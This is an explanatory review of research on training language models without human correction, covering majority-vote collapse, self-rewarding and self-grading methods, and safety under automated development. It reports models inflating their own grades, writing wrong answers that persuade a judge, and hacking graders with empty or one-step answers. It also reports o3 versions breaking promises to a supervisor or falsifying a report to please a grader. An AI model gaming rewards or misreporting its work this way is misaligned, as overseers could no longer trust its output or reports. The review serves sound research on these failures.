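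A more dependable method is to set aside some correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that performance on several tests peaked at nearly the same training step, and that 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to identify that step, so they could stop training close to it. A small amount of ground truth was also enough to choose good image models in the experiments on disentanglement.

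### How a wrong answer reinforces itself

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when the majority is wrong. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. Ten attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right answer, and two give another wrong answer. Majority vote rewards the ten and not the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are mistaken. If the ten attempts had been right, all 16 rewards would have been correct. The reward is most accurate when the model is confidently right and least accurate when it is confidently wrong. Each update makes the model more confident, which makes the next reward even less accurate on problems where the model was wrong. Tan and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

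Tan and colleagues measured three properties of rewards for confidence or agreement: how large the errors are, how closely the rewards follow the model's own preferences, and whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly withhold reward from right ones. These properties change together in real training, so to separate them, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the correct rewards.

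Larger reward errors slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Failing to reward a right answer weakens the push in the correct direction, whereas rewarding a wrong one also adds a push in another direction. Rewards that closely followed the model's preferences strengthened learning when the majority answer was right and reinforced the mistake when it was wrong. When the model was actually trained on majority votes, errors accumulated, and a growing share of them came from rewarding wrong answers.

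### Whether errors cancel or spread

A model trains on many problems at once, and each update to its parameters affects its output on all of them. Wilson and colleagues argue that this makes wrong votes much less harmful than they look. In their experiments, less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution to the update, and the rest came from other problems in the batch.

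If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct votes add up because those votes have something in common. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority vote with those from correct answers on five models and found that, apart from sampling noise, they pointed in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82 per cent of them.

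Whether the errors share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are. Randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of the correct rewards preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule that picked out the longest correct attempts and the shortest incorrect ones did not. Over a whole run, training on correct answers still ended ahead of training on majority vote, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail when the same misconception affects many problems.

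Ding explains how errors that start out unrelated could come to share a direction. The explanation uses a simplified model with $N$ yes-or-no problems. The learner's leaning on problem $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a general tendency to say yes or no, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that tendency's influence. On average, training changes the leaning at the rate

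$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F(z_i)$ is the push that majority vote gives the learner towards its current most likely answer on problem $i$, and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term, the sharpening on a single problem, shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term does not shrink, because every problem that comes up changes the general tendency.

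If half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, the pushes cancel and the general tendency stays at zero. If chance tips it slightly towards yes, the push strengthens on problems that lean towards yes and weakens on those that lean towards no. The average push then favours yes, which tips the tendency further. With three votes per problem, this feedback operates while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 0.79. Above that level, a problem resists the general tendency. Collapse depends on whether the general tendency takes over before the individual problems settle, and a larger training set gives the tendency more time to do so.

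In one set of simulations, the favoured answers started with a probability of 0.62 and were right on 80 per cent of problems. Half the runs collapsed when there were about 536 problems. In much larger problem sets, every problem ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell to 50 per cent while the reward went almost to 1. The similarity between this threshold and the one He and colleagues found is a coincidence, since Ding chose the value of $\lambda$. Other values gave thresholds ranging from 60 to 5,750 problems.

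Ding found better evidence about the cause in a small neural network whose task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version so that no parameter could shift all its answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, collapse returned, and a strong enough one caused it in virtually every run. However, forecasts based on the network before self-training were right in only 71 per cent of cases, no more often than always forecasting collapse. Ding has not tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

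Ding agrees with Wilson and colleagues that errors do lasting damage when they share a direction, but the two disagree about whether this is likely under majority vote. Both could be right about different stages of training, because Wilson and colleagues measured how errors align in their main model over its first 20 steps, when a general tendency that began as noise might still be too small to detect.

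### Whether training can avoid collapse

He and colleagues conclude that collapse under intrinsic rewards is a fundamental limit, and that better engineering affects only its timing. They make an exception for small training sets, and see more promise in external checks such as evaluating an arithmetic expression. Their evidence is strong for the five rewards they tested, each computed from a single model. Other researchers have had some success by changing what the model can influence.

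Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and rewarded later attempts for matching them. As with keeping the translation program's first marker, the drawback is that the standard never improves. The method kept training stable and did about as well as voting afresh each time. But accuracy can still collapse with a fixed reward. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates with votes from a single set of attempts, reusing those attempts instead of generating new ones, and accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero.

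Easier problems help too. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO's problems on which the model's votes agreed most, which can be selected without knowing the correct answers. Training on these problems for three passes did not cause collapse, and the results were comparable to training on all of DAPO with an answer key. This fits Ding's theory, in which problems are exceptions to the general tendency once the model is confident about them. The method leaves out harder problems, so anyone who needs a model to learn those would still have to deal with them.

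Ye and colleagues trace collapse to the tokens of the final answer, because a model can win votes by making a popular answer more likely without reasoning any better. Their method computes the reward from the answers but trains the model only on the reasoning before them. Runs remained stable, and the three models' average scores came within 0.7 points of those from training on correct answers. Ding's theory may explain this, because many problems could share a preference for a particular final answer.

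Blocking one shared tendency may not be enough. Ding added a reward for keeping the answers balanced across problems, which prevented collapse in the simplified model. The neural network also stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers now followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

Tan and colleagues replaced the single voter with two versions of the same model, trained on different problems. The method, called RLER, pools their votes, gives partial credit to less popular answers when the vote is uncertain, and limits how much the models learn from answers they disagree on. At the end, it merges the two models. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests. The first column shows the average accuracy of single attempts, and the second shows the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

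| Training | Single attempts | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

On single attempts, RLER nearly matched training on correct answers. But all three intrinsic rewards in the table lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed, as expected from sharpening. The models became better at producing answers they could already find but lost some that they used to find occasionally, with RLER losing the fewest.

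RLER also improved steadily as the training set grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 examples, which is the best evidence so far against the view that collapse is inevitable. He et al. count votes among several models as intrinsic rewards too, but did not test them. Some researchers go further and take the reward from outside the model being trained. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward answers to which a separate model assigns high probability. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses votes to choose a candidate answer and a proof check to decide whether to accept it. Using a second model makes the first less likely to be rewarded for its own mistakes, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both models make, and two versions of one model are likely to share many.

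## Experiments with language models that grade their own answers

Majority voting works only when every attempt ends in a short answer that a program can compare with the others, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a letter of complaint. For open-ended work, a model can instead grade its own answers. Like the translation program, it may then raise its grades without improving its answers, either by grading more leniently or by writing whatever it tends to grade highly.

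### How self-rewarding training works

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, and two small sets of data. One contained 3,200 instructions with good human-written answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a justification and a score out of 5. An early version of the model wrote these judgements, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Training on both sets produced the first model in the series. Each later round had four steps:

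1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, following a prompt that adds up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the three grades are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, unless their grades are equal. Training then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, a technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

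The newly trained model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The table shows Yuan and colleagues' results for the first three models. To decide the wins, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (starting data only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
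| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model's agreement with people rose only slightly, but this is the more surprising result because the model received no new examples of judging after the start. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at one gets better at the other.

The wins are harder to interpret, because the answers more than doubled in length and models used as judges tend to prefer long answers. Members of the team compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later models. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a control on length. Wins rose from 22.9 to 35.5 per cent over four rounds while the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,005 characters, so length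 doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The gains shrank in both experiments. A fourth model in the original series reached 23.0 per cent, and the last round of the repeat added only 0.6 points. The models improved little at mathematics and logic. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60.3 per cent for the first model to 57.7 per cent for the third. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

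The researchers also used an outside model to decide when to stop each round of training. Every 200 steps, they had Claude 2, another company's model, compare the latest answers with earlier ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would have happened if they had relied only on the trained model's own grades. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

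### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the gains. They replace the written grade with something easier to analyse, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

This makes it a confidence reward, like those in the previous section. The theory measures how unsure the starting model is by

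$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^* \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*$ is the answer that the starting model considers most likely. If that answer has a probability of 0.001 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round of training can then fail, whatever algorithm it uses, unless the number of examples $n$ is large compared with $\kappa_0$. Failure means that the new model still gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half.

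Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{with}\quad A = c^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability of the favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ measures its smallest lead over the runner-up. The term $B_T$ is the effect of a poor start. It shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues argue that this explains why repeated self-rewarding succeeds where one round would fail.

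Despite the exponential decay, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Because $c$ covers every round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so the decaying term is never larger than the term that remains.

Like the sharpening theorem, this one concerns confidence rather than correctness. If training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.99, that is a success under the theorem. Fu and colleagues say that fitting an external preference is not the aim of the early rounds. Their result explains how a model can become self-consistent, but it does not by itself explain the improvement that people noticed in Yuan and colleagues' models.

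### When the grade itself is the reward

Africa and Ting studied the most direct form of self-grading, in which a model writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and receives $g$ as its reward. Their lemma compares an action $a_w$ that always yields the maximum reward of 1 with any honest action $a$, whose expected reward is at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. If $a_w$ is always available, then in every state $s$

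$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the total discounted reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose that a model earns at most 0.2 per step by grading itself honestly and 1 by claiming a perfect score. Whatever it does now, it can claim perfect scores from the next step on, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Claiming a perfect score now therefore earns at least 0.8 more than grading honestly, however much the model values later rewards. A model that always graded honestly would lose at least 0.8 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its total discounted reward would be at most 2, compared with 10 for a model that always claimed a perfect score.

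Unlike the agents in the proofs on self-modification, the model doesn't need to rewrite its own code to do this. The lemma doesn't imply that its answers will get worse, but once the grade is always 1, the reward gives it no reason to improve them. Nor does the lemma show that training will find this policy, which is why Africa and Ting ran an experiment with three conditions:

- *Control*: the model writes an answer, and the reward is its true score.
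- *Honest*: the model also grades its answer, but the reward is still the true score.
- *Selfgrade*: the model grades its answer, and the grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controls. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" was the ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

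Summarisation gave the clearest result. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so making the grade the reward accounts for about 0.37 of it. They describe the remaining 0.55 as overconfidence. Some of that could also be a mismatch of scales, because a good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score.

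Inflation on film reviews was milder, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right. This is consistent with the lemma, since a model can claim a perfect score for a correct answer as easily as for a wrong one. In the Honest condition, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was close to zero or negative.

Africa and Ting acknowledge that two fairly small models and three tasks are limited evidence, and that writing a high grade is a very simple kind of wireheading. Larger models might resist it or find subtler versions. They also warn that ignoring the grade during training may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

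The result doesn't directly apply to Yuan and colleagues' method. In the Selfgrade condition, training reinforces the grade along with the answer. Yuan and colleagues train only on the answers, using pairs whose grades differ, so a model that gave every answer a 5 would produce no pairs to train on. Inflated grades are therefore much less of a danger, but the model can still learn to write answers that mislead its own judgement.

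### Answers that persuade the judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this second possibility on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Meanwhile, a program compared the final answers with the known correct ones. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor* because neither the judge nor the training ever used it.

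Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge was lenient from the start, so the gap between the two was about 0.51 before training. Training widened it to 0.735.

Zhou derives an upper limit for this gap. If $p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts and $a$ is the share that are correct, then

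$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a,$$

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured gaps stay within the limit, which the table calculates from accuracy before training.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
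| 4B, school mathematics, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, school mathematics, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, school mathematics, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The limit is close to a truism, though Zhou calls it "falsifiable", because no judge can accept more than all the answers. It could fail only if accuracy fell during training. The size of the first gap, which reached 93 per cent of the limit, is more informative. The table also shows how much the result depends on low accuracy. A model that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy by switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

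A more lenient judge was only part of the cause. Zhou kept a copy of the original judge and showed it the wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones. The later wrong answers contained arithmetic errors, but they were neatly laid out, shorter on average and not padded with flattering text.

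Other judges also accepted many of these errors. Zhou assembled a panel of three models from different developers (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47 per cent in that run. The average after training across the three runs was 65 per cent. Using the panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers to 73 per cent, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted them more often.

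When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation. With another model, Gemma-3-12B, as both writer and judge, inflation appeared in only three of five runs. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy.

### Making the judge answer first

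Telling the judge to solve each problem before grading, and to reject answers when unsure, did not help much. It still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2 per cent when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the answer it was grading only if the two matched. The judge could see the answer it was grading in both cases.

Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the model has written 36. A judge that works the problem out for itself will probably write 42, and reject 36. Even if the judge gets it wrong and writes 40, it will still reject 36. It accepts the error only if it makes exactly the same mistake. If the judge works independently, then

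$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}.$$

The judge in this experiment solved 93 per cent of the problems, which gives a limit of 0.07. The rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently and comparing the results. Zhou concludes that seeing the answer influenced the judge.

However, the two procedures differ in more than the order of the steps. The ordinary judge returned a score in at most 256 tokens and could approve an answer for any reason. Under the new rule, the judge had no discretion once it had written its own answer. Some of the improvement may come from this stricter rule, and not only from having the judge write its answer first.

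This protection has three requirements:

- The judge must be able to solve the problem. In a programming test that picked the judge's favourite among 16 attempts, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.
- The task must have an answer that a program can compare, which rules out summaries and letters of complaint. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.
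- The judge's mistakes must be largely independent of the writer's. A misconception that both share will pass the test.

The first requirement is the most serious for anyone who hopes to train models beyond human ability. Qwen3-4B could check its own work in this experiment because it solved problems much better when judging answers than when writing them, since Zhou had restricted it as a writer. A model has no such advantage on a problem at the limit of its ability.

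Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge never saw the answer it was checking. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so its approval did not drift from the truth, but the writer's accuracy stayed roughly the same. This reward is similar to the agreement rewards in the previous section, because an answer earns it by matching what the model says independently.

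### A grader that never saw a correct answer

In a direct comparison, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that a grader built without human labels was harder to exploit than one built with them. A *process reward model* grades each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. Developers normally train one on solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, or on labels derived from correct final answers.

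Gadetsky and colleagues used neither. They took an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, inserted a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after the first that might be wrong, and measured how likely the model found those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first mistake at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

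Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus after the first step, 0.8 to a plus after the second, and 0.7 to a minus after the third. A first mistake at step 3 then has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A first mistake at step 2 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, so the score favours step 3. The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so each could serve as context for the next, and trained a grader to pick the positions with the highest joint score.

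Even this score could become very high if the grader gave every solution the same label, such as "no mistakes", whatever the solutions contained. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore added a penalty for giving nearly all of a batch the same label. The finished grader was better at finding the first mistake in a solution than the original model was when it judged solutions one at a time. On mathematics olympiad problems, the score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 29.4 to 42.7 out of 100.

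The researchers then used the unsupervised grader as the reward for training three other models, and compared it with a supervised grader that had learned from human labels on the same solutions. With the supervised grader, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to hack the reward in fewer than 50 steps, and a smaller version did so after several hundred. With the unsupervised grader, both models completed all 532 steps with no sign of hacking, and the smaller one averaged about 4 points more on three mathematics tests than a copy trained on correct final answers.

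The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both graders. With the supervised grader, it began to give empty or meaningless answers around training step 30, and the grader rated them highly. With the unsupervised grader, it learned around training step 100 to write one correct step of a solution and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7|=3$, it explained only that there were two cases and received a reward of 0.99 out of 1.

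To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another grader with the supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised grader. The empty answers disappeared, but the model still hacked the reward by putting its whole solution into a single step. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from the labels, not the training method. The researchers have not fully explained why these labels are more robust.

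This is good evidence that human labels don't by themselves make a grader hard to exploit. It is weaker evidence about self-grading, because the grader was a separate, larger model that did not change while the others trained. The comparison also used only one set of solutions and one family of models. The one-step answers show that a grader can grade every step correctly and still reward a useless answer.

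### Learning to please the grader

In all these experiments, the model could learn to exploit a grader without knowing that the grader existed. A capable model might also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

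Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another. The other set reverses the two. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the developers and $f$ a style, the measure is

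$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

the difference between the two copies in how often they use style $f$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the developers.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, developers or an invented European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clearer on some tests than on others.

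They also tested what a model did when honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
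| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents had also taught the model that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The later version followed the grader's preference far more consistently, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. These were unfinished versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the public release of o3.

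To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On one style of code, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training, because a model that seeks approval may do well on alignment tests.

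The results of Højmark and colleagues suggest a further problem for self-grading, although they did not study models that grade themselves. When the grader is separate, its designers can correct what it rewards, and a reward-seeking model that learns of the correction has a reason to change its behaviour. The later version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. If the model is also the grader, it is trying to satisfy its own judgement, which the same training can change, so a correction might not last.

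## What happens to safety when training runs without human correction

Developers who want training to run without people usually automate one step at a time. Another language model compares answers in place of a person, which researchers call *AI feedback*. A program discards training text that scores badly on some measure, so nobody has to read it. The judging model follows fixed written rules instead of a reviewer deciding case by case. The system can then go through many rounds of training before anyone looks at its output.

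A system that trains without human correction still depends on decisions people made before training began. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, people wrote the marking prompt, supplied the first examples of judging and chose the outside model that helped decide when each round should stop. People also have to choose a filter's measure and cut-off, and write the rules. If the model later does something the rules don't cover, nobody is there to add a new one.

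These early decisions may account for much of the success of self-training. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained on their own text had improved in some studies and got worse in others. The successes mostly came from strong models with carefully designed prompts, sampling and filters, and the failures mostly from very small models that generated text with no guidance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore combined a fairly strong model with a simple procedure.

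The experiments used two versions of OLMo-2, an open model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens, either from nothing or by continuing the first few words of a real document, and then trained on what it had written. After three rounds of writing from nothing, the smaller model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model didn't raise the smaller model's average above its starting point.

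The researchers also trained the models on a billion tokens of real text from the collection OLMo-2's developers had assembled for its second stage of training. The smaller model's average score rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 after training on its own text. The larger model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5. The training settings were therefore not the main problem. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training does work, the credit probably belongs to pipelines in which people have "injected" outside intelligence. This is a reasonable inference, but they showed only that a plain procedure fails. They did not test whether adding a human-designed pipeline would make the same models improve, and they measured ability rather than safety.

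### How much the leading laboratories have automated

No leading laboratory has removed people from model development, but AI does a rapidly growing share of it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February (ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise it. Claude collaborated on about 90 per cent of the work but did not yet work completely autonomously. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

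OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in the same month. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026), it carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments people request and correcting much of their own work. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI.

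These descriptions come from the companies and their staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to a summary by Globaia, most of the speed-up came from AI that helped researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

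Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no visible bottleneck would stop the pace from rising further. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means an AI system designing its own successor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

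### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that safety inevitably declines once people withdraw completely. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed reward hacking.) According to their "self-evolution trilemma", a society of AI agents can't have all three of these properties:

- *Continuous self-evolution*: the agents keep learning from their own interactions.
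- *Complete isolation*: they receive no human labels or other outside correction.
- *Safety invariance*: they remain as well aligned with human values as they were at the start.

To make this precise, they imagine a system that meets human standards perfectly. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that it would produce the text $z$, and let $P_t(z)$ be the probability that the real agents produce it in round $t$. Nobody has to be able to write $q$ down. The agents' departure from human standards is

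$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

which is zero when the two match and grows when the agents rarely produce what the standard calls for. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the parameters of all the agents in round $t$, the system is isolated when

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, q) = P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t).$$

Given the agents' present state, knowing what people want would not help predict the next state. Human standards influenced the starting model, and everything afterwards comes from that model and chance.

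The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies. It holds that processing a message can't add information about its source, just as a photocopy can't contain details that were missing from the page. Here it gives

$$I(q;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(q;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the agents' parameters reveal about the human standard. For this to mean anything, $q$ has to be uncertain, one of several standards that people might have had.

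### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality shows that isolated agents can't learn anything new about what people want, whatever training method is used. If people change their minds, or if the starting model was wrong about what they wanted, isolated agents can't discover this except by luck.

But the symbol is $\le$, so the information may also stay the same. The amount of information also doesn't determine how the agents behave. Suppose the only standard is which side of the road to drive on, left and right are equally likely to be correct, and a simulated driver starts out on the correct side 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who watches for long enough can tell which side is correct, so the driver's parameters contain 1 bit about the standard. If self-training makes the driver always keep to the correct side, the parameters still contain 1 bit. They also contain 1 bit if self-training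 makes the driver always keep to the wrong side, because someone who knows about the reversal can work out the correct side. The inequality therefore permits both a safe driver and one that will crash.

An isolated system can also keep a copy of its original model, which preserves everything that model contained about human standards, however far the working copy drifts. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose comparing the agents with the original every few rounds and restoring an earlier version if they have moved too far. This requires no new information from people, which counts against the claim that isolation makes safety impossible to preserve. However, a limit on drift may also prevent useful changes.

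### Why rare behaviour may disappear

The claim that safety declines comes from a separate argument about sampling. In each round the agents generate $N$ examples and train on them. If a kind of behaviour has probability $p$, the chance that it is completely missing from the examples is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-Np}.$$

In a set of 1,000 examples, behaviour that occurs once in 100 will almost certainly appear, but behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent. If it is absent, training does nothing directly to preserve it.

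Wang and colleagues next add an assumption, which they call *locality of maintenance*. If neither a kind of behaviour $A$ nor anything similar appears in the examples, its expected probability after training satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder. If the remainder is small, the behaviour becomes rarer, is more likely to be missing next time, and so becomes rarer still. When this happens to safe behaviour, the agents either do more unsafe things or concentrate on a few of the safe ones. Both increase the departure from $q$.

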